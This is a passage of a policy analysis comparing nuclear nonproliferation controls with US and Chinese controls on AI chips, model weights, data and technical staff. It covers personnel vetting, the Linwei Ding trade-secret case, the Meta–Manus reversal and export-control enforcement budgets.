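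Civilian use of AI is also far wider than that of nuclear technology. Iran's large nuclear program has 22 declared facilities. By 2025 the website Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public AI models, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), and people can run many of them on ordinary computers. Gomes argues that restricting such models would push users toward places without supervision, and favors chip-level checks overseen by an international body somewhat like the IAEA. Such checks are plausible for large data centers, but no inspectorate could visit everyone who has downloaded a model.

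Politics is another obstacle. Hatz recounts the argument that the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international nuclear control in 1946 because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead, and that the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Most countries admitted inspectors because they had signed a treaty and expected something in return. China has made no such agreement over AI, so the United States has mainly built the supplier's half of the nuclear system, export controls and interdiction, without inspections to check what happens after delivery.

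Time may be the most important difference between detecting a secret nuclear plant and detecting a secret training run. In the earlier example, three weak methods had a 65 percent chance of exposing a secret plant within five years. Over three months, about as long as a large training run might last, the same methods would have only a 5 percent chance. Building a data center takes longer than the run and is much harder to hide, so governments that want to copy the nuclear approach would do better to look for data centers before training starts.

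## Vetting and restricting people as one layer among several

Governments control people in three ways: they vet those who have access to something sensitive, forbid their own nationals to help a rival, or keep foreign nationals away from technology at home. Vetting mainly protects an object, such as a bomb or a file of model weights. The other two are meant to keep know-how from a rival, which can also develop it independently.

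### How the United States vets nuclear workers

The armed forces and the Energy Department each run a program for people who work with nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sorts jobs by access and knowledge. A missile crew member, who has both, holds a "critical" position. A crane operator who moves weapons without understanding how they work holds a "controlled" one, and a cook without access is outside the program. Commanders must certify no more positions than the mission needs.

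Before certifying anyone, an official checks the person's security clearance, reviews their personnel and health records, and interviews them. Drug testing is mandatory. Investigators repeat the background check every five years. Between checks, supervisors and colleagues are supposed to report any change in behavior that might make the person unreliable.

The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2004) covers people with access to large quantities of weapons-usable material, people who work on nuclear explosives, and people who know the weak points in the protection of shipments. They must be recertified every year, based on reviews by a supervisor, medical staff, management and security officials, and take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. Officials must resolve any doubt against the employee. The department treats vetting as a fallback for access it cannot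 remove. Before adding a job to the program, managers must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make that unnecessary, and adopt those controls if practicable.

Even certified people must follow the two-person rule around a nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* calls this rule the most important part of procedural security. It requires two certified people who each know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The military may certify someone provisionally during a background investigation, but it doesn't pair two provisionally certified people.

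The programs depend heavily on colleagues reporting one another, and in 2014 that failed badly at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Launch officers had been sharing answers to proficiency tests. Seventeen officers admitted that they at least knew about it, and none had told their leaders, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* (Harper, 2014) reports that investigators discovered the cheating only because they found test material on officers' phones during a drug inquiry. At least 82 launch officers eventually faced discipline, according to PBS's *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (2014). Nobody stole or misused a weapon, but some of the most closely screened people in the country had put loyalty to the group ahead of their duty to report.

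Bunn and Sagan give other reasons not to rely on screening. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had been a trusted employee for many years. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Honest people can also give way to threats. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from a Belfast bank whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The gang held both managers' families hostage. (Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part, and a court acquitted him.) A two-person rule protects well against one greedy employee but much less well against a gang or intelligence service that can put pressure on two.

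### What AI laboratories ask of their staff

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights describes five security levels. The first requires little of staff beyond basic training. The others go further:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures aimed at staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Regular training and drills; insiders are outside the threat model |
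| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Insider-threat program; several people must approve sensitive access |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Occasional integrity tests of employees; vetting of investors |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Supervised access for everyone; routine inspection of devices |

RAND considered level 5 out of reach in 2024. Its experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

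A hypothetical example shows why the number of people with access matters. Suppose one employee in 500 would steal the weights if given the chance. If 1,000 people have access, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one of them would steal the weights. Vetting that removes half of the potential thieves lowers this to 63 percent, while cutting access to 30 people without any vetting lowers it to 6 percent. The cut is also less disruptive than it sounds, because most employees who use a model don't need to read the weights file. RAND recommends giving them an interface that lets them run or adjust the model but not easily copy it.

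AI laboratories have taken some steps toward vetting and restricting their staff. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened staff screening because of concern about Chinese espionage, and in 2025 that OpenAI was limiting which employees could discuss new algorithms. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that access to its model weights required authorization from two people. But it did not promise that the security standard it adopted then would stop sophisticated insiders, whom the nuclear programs were designed to catch.

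A private company would struggle to copy those programs in full. Nuclear workers agree to let officials see their medical records and credit reports, and accept that any doubt counts against them. An AI researcher with several job offers has little reason to accept those terms, and most researchers would give up their privacy to protect model weights they never need to access. But a laboratory could reasonably ask this of a few dozen people who administer the systems that hold the weights.

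### Forbidding Americans to help Chinese chipmakers

The October 2022 chip rules also restricted people. From October 12, a "US person" needed a license to support the production of advanced chips in China, even if no American product was involved. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone physically in the United States. "Support" includes shipping and servicing machines.

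The rule affected staff immediately. The Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule. The American toolmakers Lam Research and KLA pulled engineers out of Yangtze Memory (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, and YMTC asked American employees in important technical jobs to leave. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. These executives had to consider whether to give up their jobs or their American citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the toolmaker AMEC, kept his job, and the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese citizen again.

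In October 2023, BIS narrowed the rule by exempting Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in certain partner countries. The restriction then applied mainly to Americans employed by Chinese firms.

The rule's effect on Chinese production is hard to isolate because controls on chipmaking equipment arrived in the same week. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. That October the analysis firm TechInsights found a YMTC memory chip that it ranked as the most advanced in any consumer device. The rule did not stop either company, but this is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because SMIC had made chips of a similar generation before October 2022 and both companies already had foreign machines.

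The rule probably did the most harm in its first months, by taking away field engineers. Chip factories depend on their suppliers' staff to install, tune and repair machines that nobody else fully understands, so withdrawing those staff interrupts work immediately. By contrast, an executive who has spent ten years at a Chinese company has already taught colleagues much of what they needed, and can change citizenship to avoid the rule.

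AI research has no close equivalent of the field engineer. DeepSeek trained V3 without a visiting team from an American laboratory, and Chinese universities produce many AI graduates. A US-persons rule for AI would therefore mostly affect Americans who work for Chinese AI companies. Those companies would lose some experience, but they would not lose a service they depend on.

### Foreign nationals and the cost of keeping them out

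Under the deemed export rule, BIS classifies foreign staff by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer born in Shanghai who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Employers who sponsor a skilled worker's visa must state whether they need an export license for that person.

BIS has used this power cautiously in AI. It left deemed exports out of the license requirements it added for advanced chip technology in October 2023, and the Diffusion Rule exempted laboratories' permanent foreign employees. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic broke with that practice. It would have required a Canadian engineer at the company to have a license to work on a model she had helped build.

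Such rules reach a large part of the workforce. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, traced the authors of papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The rest came from elsewhere, so more than 60 percent had studied abroad first. (A first degree is a rough guide to birthplace and doesn't show current citizenship.)

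The best evidence that suspicion drives people away comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022 and led to many investigations of academics. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 61 percent said they had thought about leaving the country. Stanford researchers later found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 percent after 2018 and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better salaries in China may explain part of the increase.

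Thinking about leaving is also much more common than leaving. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, looked up 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 of them still there in 2025. This suggests that the United States has lost some talent to existing restrictions, but that most of the best Chinese researchers have stayed. It is weak evidence of how they would have responded if a rule as broad as the June letter had lasted.

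A few departures can matter a great deal. The United States revoked the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's security clearance in 1950 and in 1955 let him leave for China, where he led its missile development. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* gives two recent cases. Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 for a generously funded AI institute in Beijing, after feeling marginal and under suspicion in America. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist whom a US court sentenced for hiding Chinese funding ties, is now rebuilding his research in Shenzhen.

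In the essay, Alexander Yen argues that democracies should keep talent with money and good working conditions instead of copying Beijing's travel limits on AI researchers. Yen suggests cooling-off periods or repayment clauses where the public has paid for someone's training. Yen also says nobody has reported a high-profile move from a Western AI company to a Chinese one, but this is out of date. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in early 2025, and Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist that December. Both moves were legal, and no American control on people would have stopped them.

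### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The files covered Google's AI chips and the systems that link them into supercomputers. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Ding wanted to use the files to build a startup in China.

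Screening at hiring would probably have found nothing. According to the indictment, a Chinese company first offered Ding a senior post in 2022, three years after Google hired Ding. Continued monitoring would have had much more to detect. Ding spent months in China raising money and founded a company while still on Google's payroll, and a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office so that Ding would appear to be at work. As at Malmstrom, a colleague who might have reported the problem helped to hide it. Google discovered the earlier copying only in December 2023, after learning that Ding had presented the startup to investors in Beijing.

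A two-person rule would not have helped much either, because engineers read design documents all day. Such a rule suits rare and dangerous acts, such as opening a weapon or exporting a set of weights. Barring Chinese nationals from the files would have stopped Ding, but it would also have excluded every honest Chinese engineer on the project, and it would not have stopped an American with the same plan.

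The courts then treated Ding fairly leniently. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and the evidence did not prove that Ding had meant to work with the Chinese government. Each theft count carried up to ten years, but he was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

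In October, while Ding was appealing, the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reports five targets. Sanctions may make it harder to profit from the files, but they came more than three years after Ding had copied them. An inept thief got away with it for over a year and a half, which suggests that a competent one with an intelligence service's help could do considerably more.

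### Protecting secrets or limiting a rival's skills

Personnel controls are most useful for protecting model weights. Few people need to copy the weights, so a laboratory can limit access tightly, require two people for any export and vet the few who still have access. These measures take effect before a theft, and the laboratory loses little talent by adopting them.

These measures protect training methods less well than weights. RAND notes that a model's architecture is far smaller than its weights and that an engineer can memorize it. Many more people also need to know it. Compartments can slow the spread of such secrets, as OpenAI seems to have concluded, but researchers who can't discuss their work also invent less. It can still be worth trying to prevent the slow leak of methods, as A.Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs showed.

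The case for restricting people is weakest when the aim is to limit China's skills, because the restriction must do more good than the departures it causes do harm. Suppose the United States and China each have 1,000 top AI researchers, and 380 of the American researchers come from China, in line with MacroPolo's figure. If a strict nationality rule drove out a tenth of those 380, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, the United States would have 962 researchers and China 1,025. The rule would then have to reduce what Chinese laboratories know by about 6 percent just to restore the original balance. A narrower rule that kept Chinese nationals out of the few rooms where someone can copy the model weights might drive away almost nobody.

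Chipmaking equipment is the exception, because Chinese factories need service week after week from a small number of engineers, most of whom work for companies in the United States or allied countries. Withdrawing these engineers makes the equipment controls more effective, because a machine China already owns is worth less without someone to repair it.

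## China's combined controls on algorithms, data and technical staff

China's main technology controls keep its algorithms, data and engineers from leaving the country, whereas US chip controls keep a rival from getting something it lacks. China does not control the leading chips. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, practitioners described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Chinese laboratories still train leading models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, which they use through offshore partners. Beijing has therefore built its regime around the companies and people it can control.

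### The export catalogue

Since 2001 China's commerce and science ministries have published a catalogue of technologies that companies may not freely export. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research center, the catalogue has two parts. Technologies in the first may not leave China, and those in the second, much longer part need a license. An exporter must obtain a letter of intent before starting substantive talks with a foreign buyer, so officials learn of a proposed sale while it is still easy to stop. After the parties sign a contract, the exporter applies for the license itself.

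JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, counts the July 2025 revision as the catalogue's fourth (*輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正*, 2025). It added methods for making lithium-ion batteries, which CSET takes as a sign that China is confident of leading the world in them.

On October 16, 2026, the ministries proposed export controls on 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes a ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data. The ban would also cover AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defense and core government work. Exporters would need a license for other important large models and for designs for AI chips with stacked components. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, adds that the ministries would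 ban exports of technology for writing and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities.

One part of the proposal took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue comes into force. It requires exporters to register any listed technology with the commerce ministry before it leaves China, even if the export is already under way. The announcement, reproduced in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), also requires registration when the technology stays in China but its owner or controller becomes foreign. Registration gives the ministry details of the parties, destination, purpose and expected price, but it is not a license.

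The commerce ministry has also taken a position on whether remote use of a model is an export, the question American lawyers argued over after the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Its test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants to use a restricted Chinese model. The developer can sell the bank access through an app or programming interface without a license, but needs one to install the model on the bank's own servers. If the developer puts the model on its own cloud abroad, it can qualify for an automatic license, because the ministry considers that risk easier to control.

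### What the catalogue did to the TikTok sale

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's US business. Two weeks later Beijing added "personalized push technology based on data analysis" to its catalogue of export-restricted technologies, according to IT Architects Alliance's *Will TikTok's Core Algorithm Face Export Bans?* The description fits the system that chooses each user's next video, which was a large part of the app's value to a buyer. Chinese experts advised ByteDance to pause its negotiations and deal with the export licensing first.

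The 2020 sale fell through partly because of the catalogue. American courts also blocked Trump's attempt to ban the app, and the Biden administration then dropped the effort. The catalogue mattered more after 2024, when Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban. Under the deal that closed in January 2026, a group including Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took control of a joint venture, while ByteDance kept just under 20 percent. Chinese officials had said the deal would license the algorithm, and the venture retrains it on American users' data.

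The license requirement gave Beijing a say in a sale that Congress had ordered, and ByteDance was able to keep ownership of the algorithm, its most valuable technology. But a version of it now runs in Oracle's American data centers.

### Data: thresholds that count people

The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law both took effect in 2021. The first creates a category of "important data", whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. The second protects information about individuals, with stricter rules for sensitive kinds such as health and financial records. Before sending important data or large amounts of personal information abroad, a company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. For smaller transfers of personal information, it can sign a standard contract with the recipient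 or obtain a certificate.

The regulator set detailed thresholds in 2022 and relaxed them in March 2024. The table gives the rules for companies that do not operate critical infrastructure. The 2022 column applies only to companies that handled data on fewer than a million people, because those that handled more needed an assessment for any transfer of personal information.

| Data sent abroad | From September 2022 | Since March 2024 |
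|---|---|---|
| Important data | Assessment | Assessment |
| Ordinary personal data, over 1 million people | Assessment | Assessment |
| Ordinary personal data, 100,000 to 1 million people | Assessment | Contract or certificate |
| Ordinary personal data, under 100,000 people | Contract or certificate | Nothing |
| Sensitive personal data, over 10,000 people | Assessment | Assessment |
| Sensitive personal data, under 10,000 people | Contract or certificate | Contract or certificate |

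The regulator also shortened the counting period, which now starts on January 1 of the current year instead of the previous year. It exempted routine transfers such as hotel bookings and some personnel records. Companies can now assume their data are not "important" unless the authorities have told them otherwise or published a notice saying so.

A chatbot company that sent 400,000 users' account details to a foreign server would have needed an assessment in 2023 but only a contract or certificate in 2025. If it sent their conversations, it could easily exceed the limit for sensitive data, because many of them might mention an illness or a debt.

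These thresholds measure how many people a dataset describes, which has little to do with its value for training AI. A dataset of a million solved programming problems could leave China freely if it identified nobody and no authority had classified it as important. The data rules therefore protect privacy and state secrets better than a laboratory's technical lead.

The October 2026 proposal would ban exports of models trained on the most sensitive data. This would close a gap between the data rules and the catalogue. A developer could otherwise train a model on data that is barred from leaving China and then export the model, along with any of that data its weights had retained.

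### Staff: published law and reported practice

The press has reported restrictions on technical staff that go further than those in published law. DeepSeek employees began handing in their passports in March 2025, soon after the company's R1 model made it famous, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Employers tell staff that their work may give them access to state or commercial secrets, and describe the arrangement sometimes as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. The Wall Street Journal reported around the same time that officials were warning leading AI entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States, partly because they feared the entrepreneurs would leak technical information or be detained by American authorities.

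In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, points out that Beijing had held the passports of academics and state-company executives for years, so the extension to private AI firms was the new part. The restrictions reportedly affect founders, researchers and executives, but it is unclear whether seniority or the kind of work decides who needs approval. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and neither Nusca nor The Next Web cites a published rule requiring approval.

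Two published regulations followed. New rules on outbound investment took effect on July 1, 2026. The Australian Institute of International Affairs quotes a clause that restricts companies from sending technical staff abroad, or giving technical guidance or training across borders, in connection with prohibited exports. Without such a clause, a company barred from exporting a technology might instead send engineers who know how to rebuild it.

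Since September 15, exit rules have allowed the commerce ministry and other central departments to bar Chinese citizens from leaving China if they have violated export control or technology trade rules and may thereby endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that both conditions must hold, and that officials may not bar people just because of their occupation or employer. Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, points out that these bans have no fixed time limit, whereas bans on the other two grounds in the same article of the rules last from six months to three years. Officials must explain a ban in writing unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

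Under the new exit rules, an engineer who has memorized a training method but broken no rule should be free to leave China, but may be unable to get their passport back from their employer. Officials can also use the 2013 exit law to stop anyone whose departure may endanger national security or interests.

### How Meta lost Manus

Beijing undid Meta's purchase of Manus before most of the new rules existed. Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

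In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check Meta's acquisition of Manus against rules on foreign investment, technology transfers and export controls, Quartz (2026) reported. In March China barred Manus co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). Meta said that month that the deal was legal and that it expected a good outcome.

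On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. The order, a one-line statement according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026), gave no reasons. The law firm O'Melveny noticed that it referred to the Manus "project" rather than a legal entity, apparently to cover the Chinese business behind the Singapore registration. The firm concluded that moving a company's seat abroad will not put it beyond Beijing's reach if its core technology, founders or research facilities come from China or keep ties there.

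Meta complied, and by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to phase Manus out, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that early investors, including the Chinese company Tencent, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion and were considering turning it into a joint venture incorporated in China. In July, Chinese authorities were still investigating whether Manus's attempt to leave China had violated export control law, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026).

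In August Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since Meta's purchase. On October 8 Butterfly Effect announced that it was independent again and had raised more than US$500 million (S$639 million), according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent joined it.

Beijing thus reversed the completed sale of a Singapore company to an American one. The founders' presence in China probably helped a great deal, because the authorities would have had far less leverage over them in Singapore. But Meta had owned Manus for about five months by the time it separated the two companies' data, and reversing the sale could not remove the knowledge Meta's engineers had gained in that time.

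### Which control meets which exit

A company trying to leave China after September 2026 would find a control on nearly every route that Manus took.

| Way out | Control it meets | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sell to a foreign buyer | Foreign investment review; registration when control of listed technology passes abroad | Published law |
| Move the headquarters and license technology to it | Export catalogue | Published law |
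| Send a team to rebuild the technology abroad | Outbound investment rules | Published law |
| Let engineers leave one at a time | Exit bans after a violation | Published law |
| The same, with no violation | Travel approvals and surrendered passports | Press reports |
| Take user data along | Security assessment | Published law |
| Bring in American investors | Advance clearance for US capital | Press reports |

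The Next Web reports that in late April, China's planning agency and other departments told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to turn down US money in new funding rounds unless they had clearance.

Most of these controls block different ways for technology to leave China, so each makes the others more useful. A ban on selling a company achieves little if its engineers can resign and start again in Singapore, and holding the engineers' passports doesn't stop the company from emailing its code abroad. Han Kun's lawyers therefore advise companies to check the relocation of a core team, a move to a foreign competitor or a change of ownership against all the relevant rules together. They list cloud storage, remote access and even conversation among the ways controlled technology might cross the border.

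The controls still have gaps. The clause on sending staff abroad covers prohibited exports, so teams working on technology that is restricted but not prohibited have more freedom. The exit rules can also come too late, because they require a violation first and an exit ban has little effect on someone who has already left.

China's lack of leading chips creates a larger gap in its controls. A laboratory that trains a model on Blackwell chips abroad has to send code and data to them, and the finished weights first exist outside China. The October proposal would give automatic licenses to Chinese companies that run their own computing centers abroad, have chips made in foreign factories or conduct joint research with foreign resources. The ministry presents these as openness measures, but they also largely correspond to what Chinese developers cannot yet do at home. A government with enough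 advanced chips of its own could set stricter rules.

### What is left to protect when the weights are public?

Chinese laboratories give away some of their best models. On July 16, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for front-end coding, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Moonshot uploaded the full weights on July 27. Anyone with enough chips can now run the model, so controls on selling Moonshot or moving it abroad would not keep Kimi K3 in China.

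Those controls can still protect Moonshot's ability to build its next model. A model download does not include the training data, the code that ran the cluster, the lessons of failed experiments or the staff. Manus is an even clearer case, because it had no leading model to protect. At launch it ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Beijing kept Manus's team and engineering from Meta.

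This protection is limited because DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories also publish many of their methods. The regime mostly protects what companies choose not to publish, which probably includes the most commercially important techniques.

Publishing model weights also serves the Chinese state. The Jamestown Foundation describes support for open weights as part of a national strategy and a hedge against US limits on computing power. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, finds that open release and low prices have sped up the adoption of Chinese models worldwide. If the government wants foreign developers to depend on Chinese models, it has good reason to keep the weights available.

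Beijing nevertheless considered limiting overseas access to Chinese models in 2026. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The capabilities of American models such as Claude Mythos had added to the officials' concern. Yet laboratory leaders told the Asia Society that month that they had felt no government pressure to close their models.

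In his speech at the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping urged countries to encourage open source, but also to ensure that AI stays secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argued in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that people who heard only the support for open source had misread the speech, and that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

The October proposal would largely allow open publication. The catalogue would not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. A developer that wants to publish restricted AI technology would get an automatic license, which the ministry says it will grant almost as soon as the developer files. Models on the banned list do not appear to qualify for this license, so a laboratory could not publish the weights of a model trained on the state's most sensitive data.

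Beijing did not stop open releases, but under the proposal the developer of an important model would have to file with the ministry before publishing it. The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the outflow, even though it is not doing so now. That is a fair reading, but Beijing can only shut off future models, because nobody can recall those already released, such as Kimi K3.

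The proposal would also be most lenient toward publishing model weights, the most complete form of export. The developer in the earlier example would need an ordinary license to install its model on one Jakarta bank's servers, but only an automatic license to publish the same weights worldwide. Like the US Diffusion Rule's exemption for published weights, this difference would give a developer that mainly wants foreign users a reason to publish.

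### The official reasons and the costs

The commerce ministry says that the AI additions are meant to keep dangerous technology under control. Criminals or hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against power grids, defense companies or government systems. The ministry calls the revision routine, says that it targets no country and points out that other major economies also control such technology (*商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, was more direct about competition. He told Global Times that the catalogue helps stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies.

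The security argument is convincing for malicious code but explains little of the rest of the proposal. The proposal also covers 12 solar technologies, including production methods for perovskite cells, in which Chinese companies lead the world. Solar panels pose no comparable danger, so the aim there, as with batteries in 2025, is much more plausibly to preserve an industrial lead.

Some of the burden falls on the companies that the regime is supposed to help. A startup that cannot freely accept American money has fewer investors to choose from, and its early backers cannot count on cashing out through a foreign sale if Beijing may block it. Moonshot and several other startups have considered moving their legal home back to mainland China because they expect companies incorporated abroad to have more trouble getting approval to list their shares. Manus shows that capital is still available,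 but a young company with less revenue might struggle to raise $500 million from Chinese funds.

Recruitment may suffer more, because researchers abroad now have to consider that they could lose the freedom to leave again if they return. Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, a branch of the Carnegie Endowment, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. The Australian Institute of International Affairs cites two nuclear scientists, Yao Tongbin and Deng Jiaxian, who returned after 1949 and were persecuted during the Cultural Revolution. That precedent is distant, but having to surrender a passport could be enough to make a researcher at Google or OpenAI hesitate over an offer from Tencent.

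The restrictions also make it harder for researchers in China to collaborate with foreign colleagues, which has been a strength of Chinese academic AI research. According to The Next Web, the restrictions may be hard to enforce as they expand from a few DeepSeek employees to several thousand researchers.

No published figures show whether the travel limits keep more talent than they repel. Suppose, hypothetically, that without the limits 30 leading researchers would leave China each year and 50 would return from abroad. If the limits keep 20 of the 30 at home but discourage 25 of the 50 from returning, China's net gain falls from 20 researchers a year to 15. The limits could still be worthwhile if the 20 who stayed would otherwise have taken important secrets to a competitor. They are much harder to justify for people whose best work is already published.

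## What enforcement costs and how the cost grows with each lever

A government that adds a lever has to pay officials to write the rule, license exports under it and catch people who break it. Regulated companies bear costs too, because they hire compliance staff, wait for licenses and lose sales. The public, at home and abroad, loses access to products and may bear the cost of a trade dispute.

Each lever's enforcement cost grows with a different quantity. The cost of enforcing chip limits grows with the number of shipments and buyers, and the cost of securing model weights grows with the number of buildings that hold them. Rules on staff cost more to enforce as the number of employees grows. Rules on who may use a model cost more as the number of users grows, and there can be millions of users.

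### The government's share

BIS enforces US controls on all dual-use exports, so AI chips get only part of its budget. Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary*. The administration asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, and a House bill would provide the full amount, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*.

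Most of the increase would go to enforcement. The head of BIS, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, gave Congress these figures:

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had only 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reported an average of 26 cases and 19 leads per agent, far more than at comparable agencies. Kessler, the head of BIS, said the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

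The requested increase comes to about $480,000 per added position. At that rate, a new lever that needed 50 enforcement staff would cost about $24 million a year, which is small for a federal program. Finding the right people is probably harder than funding them. GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and assessed its staffing needs one year at a time.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that each new agent brings in fines worth 3 to 10 times what the agent costs, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026). Figures in the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* support the low end of that range. The enforcement unit had $87 million in fiscal 2025 and produced about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution.

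But fines are a poor measure of whether a control works, since a rule that everyone obeyed would bring in nothing. They also come mainly from companies with assets that the United States can reach. The three largest settlements that Kessler listed were with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment ($252 million), Cadence over design software ($95 million), and Bosch over microelectronics and automotive software ($36 million). A shell company that smuggles AI chips may have no money left by the time agents find it.

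### How many chips get through

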